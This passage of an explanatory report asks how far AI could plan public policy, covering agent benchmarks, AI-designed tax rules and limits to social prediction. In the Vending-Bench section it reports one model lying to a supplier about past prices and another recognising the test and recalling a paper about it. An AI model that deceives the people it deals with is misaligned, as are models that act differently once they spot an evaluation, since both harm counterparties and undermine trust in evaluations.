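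When stacking blocks, the model often put everything on the table first. This simple method produces valid plans but not short ones, and classical planners are still far ahead when a task requires the shortest plan. The study didn't test people, but it shows that general-purpose models have caught up with specialized software on problems that come with a complete list of actions and their effects, which policy planners seldom have.

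### A simulated year in business

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step, it reads its goal and the latest results, then chooses an action, such as sending an email. It usually keeps notes, because a long job produces more text than it can process at once.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether agents can keep this up for a simulated year. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the most money, finishing with $15,515 on average, and the best score has risen by about $820 a month.

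There are few comparisons with humans. In the first version of the test, from 2025, the only human participant finished with $844 after playing for five hours, while the best model averaged $2,218. One unpractised person's result is weak evidence of how well a good shopkeeper would do.

General ability doesn't guarantee a high score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report. The model recognized the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. This suspicion was partly justified, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. The model also missed wholesale prices by placing small orders. Its low score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real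 shop, as may the high scores of other models that recognize the test.

Some agents made money dishonestly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those lower amounts. Under the instructions, only an agent's final bank balance counted, so whoever wrote that objective shares the responsibility. GPT-6 Astra succeeded without Andon Labs ever seeing it lie, so lying wasn't necessary for success.

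Running a vending machine also gives faster feedback than most government policies do. If a price is too high, sales fall within days and the agent can lower it.

### Planning among rivals

Policy planners also have to deal with people who have their own plans. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. Players need allies, but they negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can't be sure their allies will keep their promises.

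Meta's CICERO (2022) combined a language model with a planning program to play Diplomacy. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, looked for a good move in response, and wrote messages that fitted its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

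Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen more games between CICERO and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that CICERO consistently outplayed people, mainly through tactics, but was still limited at persuading and deceiving them. A minister building a coalition would need the skills it was weaker in, although language models have improved a great deal since. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets any language model play without special training, but it was designed to compare models, so it doesn't show whether today's models persuade people better than CICERO did.

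### Twenty-seven hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more general measure of how much work an agent can do alone. It pays skilled people to complete tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

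Twenty-seven hours is between three and four working days. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, or 74 times as long. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate, they would reach a working year in about 22 months.

That wouldn't mean AI could run a policy for a year. The horizon measures an amount of work, while much of the difficulty of a five-year policy is waiting for results and noticing when conditions change. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are also self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee who knows nothing about the project, rather than for an experienced one.

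A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many parts. If a policy needs ten separate steps in a row, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But if someone can spot a failure immediately, and the agent can make up to five independent attempts at each step, its chance of success rises to 97% for each step and about 73% for all ten. An agent's usefulness on long plans therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell when a step has gone wrong. This can be harder in policy than in software, because a badly designed benefit rule may look fine for years, while a failed software test is obvious.

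Statisticians have questioned the exact figures more than the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

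*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

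AI agents do worse on work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard where success is vague or slow to appear. Sayash Kapoor told reporters that the failures on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

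The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Designing a policy is more like these tasks than like fixing a program. A ministry could already have an agent code a tax model and run a thousand versions of a reform through it, but these results give little reason to let the agent decide which reform is worth modelling.

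### A tax schedule designed by AI

Researchers have also had AI design policies directly, as Stephan Zheng and colleagues did for income tax in *The AI Economist* (2022). Their simulated workers moved around a grid, gathered and traded wood and stone, and built houses for money. The workers differed in skill, and work took effort. A simulated government set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally among the workers.

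The system learned at two levels. Each worker learned by trial and error how to get the most income after tax for the least effort. The government learned, also by trial and error, which tax rates raised a score for the whole economy. One such score was:

equality × productivity

Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 if they all have the same amount and 0 if one of them has everything. An economy with a total income of 1,000 and equality of 0.5 scores 500. If higher taxes reduced income to 900 but raised equality to 0.6, the score would rise to 540.

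Learning at both levels at once is difficult because workers change their behaviour whenever tax rates change, so rates that worked well before may then work badly. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first and then introduced taxes gradually.

They compared the result with a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate τ on an extra dollar of income at a given level:

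τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to a dollar for the average person. The number a describes how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The number e is the percentage by which people raise their income when the share they keep rises by 1%. If a is 1.5, e is 0.25, and society places no value on extra dollars for the rich (G = 0), the rate is 1 / 1.375, or about 73%. If people respond twice as strongly (e = 0.5), it falls to 57%.

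A 2020 version of the study reported that the AI's tax schedule scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. The schedule had a high rate on the top bracket, lower rates just below it, and a mix of high and low rates on smaller incomes. It scored higher even though the simulated workers learned to avoid some tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next.

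Zheng and colleagues also tested their approach on people recruited online, who played a simplified version of the game for money. With these players, the AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on the same score, and better on another score that gave more weight to people with low incomes. Most of the 16% advantage seems to have depended on how the simulated workers behaved.

### A redistribution rule put to a vote

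In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind involved people from the beginning by having groups of four play an investment game. Each player received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while three players have two coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three obvious rules would divide it very differently:

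| How the rule divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained simulated players to contribute and vote as real people had in earlier games. The AI then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The rule it found was closest to the last one in the table, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. New human players tried this rule alongside each of the alternatives, and a majority voted for the AI's rule in every comparison.

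This result is more persuasive than the AI Economist's because real people used the rule and chose it. But the game lasted only ten rounds, and no one could hide coins, leave the group or campaign to change the rule.

### Newer experiments

Later systems simulate people more realistically. *LLM Economist* (Seth Karten and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics. Another language model proposed tax rates for the current federal brackets and revised them based on how the workers responded. In the simulation, the resulting taxes produced higher welfare than taxes set by the Saez formula.

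That measurement is the weak point, because the search will favour tax schedules that benefit from errors in how the workers are simulated, such as the exaggerated reactions GPT-4 showed in survey experiments. Only a test on people can show how much of the gain is real.

Koster and colleagues ran such a test in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). An AI gave players resources from a shared pool, and the players decided how much to give back. The pool could run dry if too few people reciprocated. The AI learned to give more when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had kept too much. With human players, this produced a larger surplus than the alternatives and divided it more equally. The researchers then studied the AI's decisions and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players,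 who preferred it to the AI's policy.

All these economies leave out most of what makes policy difficult. Nobody moves abroad, sets up a shell company or challenges the tax in court. There are no banks, elections or recessions, and the government collects every tax without error or cost. The experimenters also choose the score that the AI tries to raise.

### Has anyone tried this on a real population?

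No government is known to have adopted an AI-designed tax or benefit schedule and measured the results. The best-documented real trial of anything similar was much narrower. In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19 and used an AI system called Eva to choose which ones. Each day, Eva estimated the infection rate in different groups of travellers from recent test results. It assigned most tests to groups with high estimates and some to groups it had little data on.

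In *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Greece didn't run a separate programme of random testing for comparison, so they based the estimate on Eva's records of whom it had tested and why.

Eva shows that an AI system can run part of a national policy better than a simple rule. But the government had already decided on the aim and the number of tests. Laboratories returned results within days, so Eva could correct a wrong estimate almost at once, and travellers had little chance to adapt to its choices. People who pay a new tax, by contrast, have years to adapt, and many will have changed their jobs, prices or investments because of it before the revenue figures reveal a mistake.

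## How far can any mind predict a society?

Slow feedback would matter less if a planner could foresee the revenue figures years ahead. There are several arguments that no planner could, because prediction has limits that greater intelligence can't overcome. Some rest on theorems, some on measurements and some on conjecture, and the theorems are less relevant to governing than they first seem.

### Chaos

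In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the present is wrong by δ, the forecast will be wrong by about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest the user can tolerate. Solving δe^(λt) = Δ for t gives the prediction horizon, as Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, explain:

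T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day, and the user can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately extends it to only about 33 days, because that halves the initial error about ten times and each halving adds two days.

The formula is a mathematical result, but *Predictability*, a review of the subject, calls it too naive for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average and applies only while errors are tiny. In ordinary chaos, better measurement always extends the horizon. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that the atmosphere might have a limit that no improvement in measurement could overcome, a possibility that physicists now call the "real butterfly effect", according to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026). *Power law error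 growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that the horizon is strictly finite if errors grow fast enough when they are small. For example, if the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

Nobody is sure how far ahead even the weather can be predicted. The usual estimate of two weeks goes back to a 1966 study of an early computer model. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged it in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using an AI weather model called GraphCast. They searched in hindsight for starting conditions that would make GraphCast reproduce the weather that followed. Across 732 forecasts for 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

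That doesn't show that anyone could have found those starting conditions at the time. Some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws, since the same starting conditions reduced a second weather model's error by at most 21%. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts about as much. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to represent the small-scale motions that supposedly set the limit.

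Nobody has equations for a society from which to calculate λ, so the claim that societies are chaotic in this sense is a conjecture. Chaos limits forecasts of particular events more than forecasts of averages. Anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though no one can predict whether it will rain there on 10 July next year. Many policies aim at averages, such as the number of road deaths in a year.

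### Predicting the lives of children

Sociologists have measured how well anyone can predict what happens to individual people. In the Fragile Families Challenge (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict the same outcomes for others.

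The organizers scored the predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent or carer had been laid off, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would have been if the model had predicted the average grade for every child. The best entries did only modestly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

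Predictions of most other outcomes for the same families have been no better. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes, such as household income (R² of 0.53), were much easier to predict. These were standard statistical models, and Cantrell and colleagues left open how newer AI methods would do.

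A Dutch contest did include newer methods. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some had government records covering about six million people. The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and is 1 for perfect predictions. The best model using government records scored 0.59. A language model trained on people's life histories scored 0.57, no better than older methods.

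The best model using a survey of only 1,382 people scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey group, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model still did at least as well after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and a model using only those answers scored 0.64, so one well-chosen question can evidently be more useful than decades of official records.

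Another language model has done better than older methods. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on the histories of about 65,000 Germans. It correctly predicted both a person's next major life event and their age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. Most of the gain was in timing, because the model was only slightly better at predicting the type of event (61.6% against 58.2%).

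### Why are lives hard to predict?

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is the data about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is how much outcomes vary among people whose data are identical. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those people. This split is a theorem, and it gives the idea of a ceiling on prediction an exact meaning. More intelligence can reduce only the learning error, because lowering the irreducible error takes different data.

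Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. In many of these families, the best model had badly mispredicted the child's grades. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for the predictions, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles spent one term doing online classes in the basement, where he played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for him, but he reported 1.75. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her mother couldn't.

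A superintelligence with the same survey data couldn't have known any of this. With better data it might have known about Lola's neighbour, but Bella's father had not yet died. The interviews also didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better.

Greater intelligence may help more with learning error. Even if all 12,942 items had been yes-or-no questions, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model can't learn what each combination means from examples alone, so it needs some prior understanding of families and schools. A system that had learned from most of what people have written about them might do better than the models in the Challenge.

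### From one person to a population

Governments often don't need to know what will happen to a particular child. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* found that the best model of individual lifespans had an R² of only 0.013. A pension fund can still plan, because it needs to know roughly how many members will die each year, not which ones. If 10,000 people each have an independent 30% chance of losing their jobs, the total will nearly always be between 2,900 and 3,100.

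This averaging works less well when people influence one another. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets to try to predict how many times people would repost links on Twitter. Their best model had an R² of 0.48, and the poster's past success alone predicted reposts almost as well as all the information they had.

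They then simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million people and tested how well a forecaster could predict the spread with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions. The forecaster knew who had shared each post first and exactly how likely others were to pass it on. When every post was equally contagious, R² was about 0.93 in the versions most like Twitter. When contagiousness typically varied by 15% between posts, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how contagious each post was. The remaining variation came from chance in who passed each post on.

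Martin and colleagues concluded that their predictions for Twitter were already close to the realistic limit of accuracy. Their simulation shows that even perfect knowledge of the starting conditions may not allow accurate prediction, but their conclusion about the real Twitter is a conjecture. Their model identified a link's topic from words in its title and didn't use the text of the article, which a language model could now process. Still, fashions, bank runs and protests also spread from person to person, so a planner should expect averages to be less useful for predicting them than for planning pensions.

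### Arguments of principle

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. Anyone who could have fully described penicillin in 1920, for example, would already have discovered it. Popper thought he could prove the central step, that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The conclusion about history also depends on how much future discoveries will matter, which is an empirical question.

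A superintelligence could overcome part of this argument by making discoveries before people did, but it still couldn't foresee its own discoveries. If it produced most new knowledge, those discoveries might be the largest gap in its forecasts. The poor record of forecasts about AI fits Popper's argument well. But Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, such as a shortage if a government caps the price of bread. A policy designer mostly needs predictions of that kind.

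David Wolpert, then at NASA, proved more generally that no computer can correctly predict everything about every physical system before it happens (*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*). His later paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device" within the world it describes, and shows that some limits on such devices hold whatever the laws of physics are.

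For example, a computer cannot correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no.

Wolpert's theorems rule out an infallible predictor, but they don't establish how often a predictor must fail or whether it will fail on questions that matter to governments. Like Bylander's theorem about planning, they are compatible with a machine far better than any person. They may matter more when several such machines exist. Wolpert proves that a universe can contain at most one "strong inference device", roughly one that can work out what the others will conclude, so two rival planners couldn't both work out each other's conclusions.

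Some complexity scientists make the broader claim that a complex system may have no model simpler than itself. Predicting its thousandth state would then require working through the 999 before it, and the forecast would arrive no sooner than the event. Carlos Gershenson adds in *Facing Complexity* (2011) that a complete model of the universe would have to contain itself. Mathematicians can prove such results for some artificial systems, but the claim that societies are irreducible in the ways that matter to a planner is a conjecture.

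A planner rarely needs a complete model. The textbook epidemic equation, which tracks only two numbers, beat most AI models at forecasting simulated outbreaks. Gershenson says in *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy* (2011) that prediction can be partial and depends on scale.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2021), by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, argues that predicting complex human behaviour "with precision" is impossible in principle. Birhane is writing about systems that sort people for jobs, loans and medical care, where imprecision can seriously harm individuals. The argument is a weaker objection to a road-safety plan, which can succeed without precise predictions about any driver.

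Helbing (2015) argues in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* that systems which learn from past data are usually bad at predicting societal tipping points. This matches how some AI models behaved when fast growth suddenly stopped. But he thinks explanatory models with a little of the right data often do better, so his criticism applies to a method of prediction rather than to every mind.

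### Nobody knows where the ceiling is

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling any outcome unpredictable without saying what information the forecaster has. Better data, better measurement or a better model might remove some of the error that now looks like chance. No one can tell from a low score how much of the error is permanent. The low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge therefore show the least accuracy that is possible, but give little evidence of how much higher it could go.

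New kinds of data can raise an apparent limit on prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by British people born in 1958, which would have been hard to use in a conventional statistical model.

Sivak and colleagues estimated one limit on prediction directly by simulating the chance involved in conception, pregnancy and failed contraception, assuming the forecaster knew everything else that mattered. The best possible F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real scores were 0.76 and 0.59, so biological chance explains only part of the error. The rest may come from missing data, weak methods or other kinds of chance, such as whether a couple stays together.

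The best current predictions could therefore probably be improved, but a superintelligence might not be able to improve them much. Combining the best Dutch models didn't help, and adding records helped little beyond about 100,000 people. If the missing information is in people's private plans, a planner would have to ask people for it or spy on them, and many societies would rightly forbid the spying.

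### Planning without long forecasts

A planner can often manage without predicting far ahead. In the chaos example, errors double every two days and the user can tolerate a hundredfold increase. Errors grow 32-fold in ten days, so a forecaster who measures the system again every ten days can stay within the limit for years without making a forecast that lasts two weeks. Without those repeated measurements, even a thousandfold improvement in the first one would not keep the error within the limit for that long.

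Martin and colleagues note that forecasts of online popularity are much more accurate when the forecaster has seen how a post does at first, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. They excluded such forecasts from their study because they don't help anyone work out how to make a successful film. Similarly, a policy's first-year results can show whether to keep it, but a government has to choose which policy to try before it has those results.

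Correcting course also works only if results arrive in time and the decision is reversible. Greece's border-testing system met both conditions. But a nursery programme that aims to raise adult earnings doesn't produce results in time, and the decision to build a large dam isn't reversible.

When correction is difficult, the planner can choose a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures. Suppose a city doesn't know whether its school-age population will grow, and has no good basis for giving odds. It estimates the net benefit of three options:

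| Option | Population grows | Population stays level | Population shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new school | 100 | 20 | −60 |
| Build nothing | −50 | 40 | 40 |
| Buy movable classrooms | 60 | 35 | 10 |

A cautious city would buy the movable classrooms. They are never the best choice, but they are at most 40 points worse than the best, while building a school could turn out 100 points worse and building nothing could turn out 150 points worse.

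Movable classrooms also make superhuman foresight less valuable. If the city had only the first two options, knowing the future could save it from a 150-point mistake, but with movable classrooms as a third option, that knowledge adds at most 40 points. Monitoring and robust choice thus help human planners as well as machines, and can narrow the gap between them. A superintelligence might still gain a lead by inventing more robust options and testing each one against thousands of simulated futures, provided the simulations include the futures that matter.

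### Many small decisions and one large one

Even if the ceiling is low, a slight edge can be valuable when a planner uses it often. Suppose an AI system picks the better of two options 60% of the time and a human official does so 55% of the time. If all their mistakes are independent, the chances of each doing better are:

| Number of decisions | AI gets more right | Official gets more right | Tie |
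|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | less than 1% |

The AI's advantage is barely noticeable on one decision, but over a thousand it gets about 50 more right on average and almost certainly finishes ahead. That near-certainty depends on its errors being independent, and a system with one false belief about small businesses could misjudge hundreds of tax audits in the same way.

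Governments make many repeated decisions like this, such as which restaurants to inspect or which defendants to hold before trial. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a statistical model could reduce pretrial detention by 40% without increasing crime. Such a model only has to rank thousands of defendants by risk somewhat better than judges do, even if it can't predict what any one of them will do.

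Decisions such as going to war or joining a currency union are different, because a government may face them only once in a generation. Suppose one such decision matters as much as the thousand small ones put together, and the AI has a 60% chance of getting it right. There is a 22% chance that the official gets it right and the AI gets it wrong, which would put the official about 950 points ahead despite the AI's 50-point lead on the small decisions. A government can sometimes reduce the risk of a reform by trying it in one region first, but it can't test a war that way.

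## Would people's knowledge and reactions defeat the plan?

Forecasting a society also differs from forecasting the weather because people have plans of their own. They change what they do when the rules change, they react to forecasts about themselves, and they may not want to tell a planner everything they know about their work and wishes. Economists have argued for about a century over how much this limits any planner. Several of their results would apply to a superintelligence too, but some are objections to a particular method, and others no longer hold if the planner can make binding promises or force people to take part.

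### When a new policy breaks an old pattern

In the 1970s, economists used large statistical models both to forecast output and employment and to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the models' short-term forecasts were good but denied that this was evidence that they could predict a policy's effects. The models described how people had behaved, which depended partly on the policies they expected. A new policy changes those expectations, so people may no longer behave as the models describe. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

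One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, the company's cost of capital is 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. Using it for a year costs the company $14 in interest and $15 in lost value, or $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price to $90 every year, so the annual cost falls by a tenth, to $26.10. If the credit lasts only one year, the company pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 next year, when new ones cost $100 again. It then pays $12.60 in interest and loses $5 in value, or $17.60. The temporary credit saves the company about four times as much in that year as the permanent one, so it gives the company a much stronger reason to buy now.

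Standard estimates treated every credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if a credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. If it came and went every year, the effect would be about 7 times the estimate.

Lucas himself predicted the effect of the credit by working out what a company would want to do, rather than by extrapolating from what companies had done. He thought economists could make good forecasts for stable rules that people understand, but not for improvised changes, because nobody can tell what people will take such changes to mean for the future. His critique is therefore an objection to extrapolating from past behavior, which a superintelligence could avoid doing.

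Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who uses machine learning in his own research, applied the critique to it in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An airline can learn from its sales records how the price of a business-class seat affects who buys one. If it then changes its rules for free upgrades, frequent flyers will recalculate their chances of getting one, and the old records won't show how much they are now willing to pay. Fernández-Villaverde argued that machine learning systems fit patterns in data and are of very little use for predicting how people will recalculate.

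That was a fair description of most machine learning in 2020. Language models can now reason about what people want, and GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of economic trials suggest that they can predict some reactions to programmes whose results they haven't seen. His point about thin evidence is harder to answer. By the end of 2019, the United States had only 292 quarters of reliable national accounts, and its economy had changed greatly over that time. Nor can any central bank set interest rates at random to see what happens.

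### A promise the planner will want to break

Lucas also argued that higher inflation reduces unemployment only when it surprises people. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But by Lucas's argument, a government that raises inflation permanently gets the inflation without the jobs, because people come to expect it.

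Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a planner who understands all of this can still do badly. In a simple version of their model:

unemployment = 5 + expected inflation − actual inflation

All the figures are percentages. The 5 is the natural rate, the level at which unemployment settles when people predict inflation correctly. Suppose the planner wants to minimize this loss:

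loss = unemployment² + inflation²

If people expect zero inflation and get it, unemployment is 5 and the loss is 25. But once employers and workers have agreed wages on that basis, the planner can break its promise and raise inflation to 2.5, which would reduce unemployment to 2.5 and the loss to 12.5. People can work this out too, so they won't expect zero. The table gives the planner's best choice for each level of expected inflation.

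| Expected inflation | Planner's best choice of inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| 3.75 | 4.375 | 4.375 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

People get the inflation they expect only in the last row, so the economy ends up there. Unemployment is no lower than with stable prices, and the loss is 50 instead of 25. The planner can't fix this by suddenly choosing zero inflation, because people would still expect 5, so unemployment would rise to 10 and the loss to 100.

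This planner knows exactly how the economy works and always picks the best action available, so a more intelligent planner would pick the same actions. The planner lacks a way to commit itself. A law that fixed inflation at zero would halve the loss by taking away the planner's freedom to choose. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case for such rules was not that policymakers "are stupid or evil". The problem arises as long as people have some idea of how the planner will behave, even if their forecasts are imperfect.

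The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes this as a time consistency problem that arises in many policy decisions. In their simplest example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that if enough of them build there anyway, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams.

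A planner with foresight can sometimes be trusted to keep its promises without a binding law. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that concern for its reputation can be enough. In the example above, breaking the promise reduces this year's loss by 12.5. But if people respond by expecting inflation of 5 next year, next year's loss will be 25 higher than if the planner had kept its promise. A planner that cares even moderately about next year will therefore keep its word, provided it expects to still be in charge.

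An AI system might be able to make more credible commitments than a minister by running a program that anyone could inspect. But a government that can replace the program can still break the promise, so the commitment is only as strong as the laws that stop the government from replacing it. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to policy rules should take effect only after a two-year delay. They also wanted rules simple enough for the public to notice when a policymaker departs from them, which would remove some of a superintelligence's advantage. A policy that responds to a thousand indicators might work better than a simple rule, but people couldn't tell whether a given change followed the policy or broke a promise.

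### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Announcing a forecast can also change people's behaviour. Suppose a health agency expects 100,000 cases of flu if it says nothing. When it announces a number, people take precautions that prevent one case for every four in the forecast. If the agency announces 100,000, there will be 75,000 cases and the forecast will be wrong. If it announces 80,000, the precautions will prevent 20,000 cases, leaving 80,000, and the forecast will be right.

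Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. The quantity must have a lowest and a highest possible value, and the outcome must change without jumps as the announced number changes. If the agency announces the lowest possible number, the outcome can't be below it, and if the agency announces the highest, the outcome can't be above it. Since the outcome changes without jumps, it must equal the announcement somewhere in that range.

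If people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose everyone stays at home if the agency forecasts at least 60,000 cases, which keeps the total to 40,000. If it forecasts fewer, nobody takes precautions and there are 100,000 cases. Every number the agency could announce is then wrong, however intelligent the agency is. It can still make a correct forecast privately.

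Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but the same bank might survive if the forecaster said it was safe. Choosing which forecast to publish then amounts to choosing the outcome. Accuracy can also conflict with the planner's aim. The health agency would prevent 5,000 more cases by forecasting 100,000 cases than by forecasting the correct 80,000, at least until people stopped believing its forecasts.

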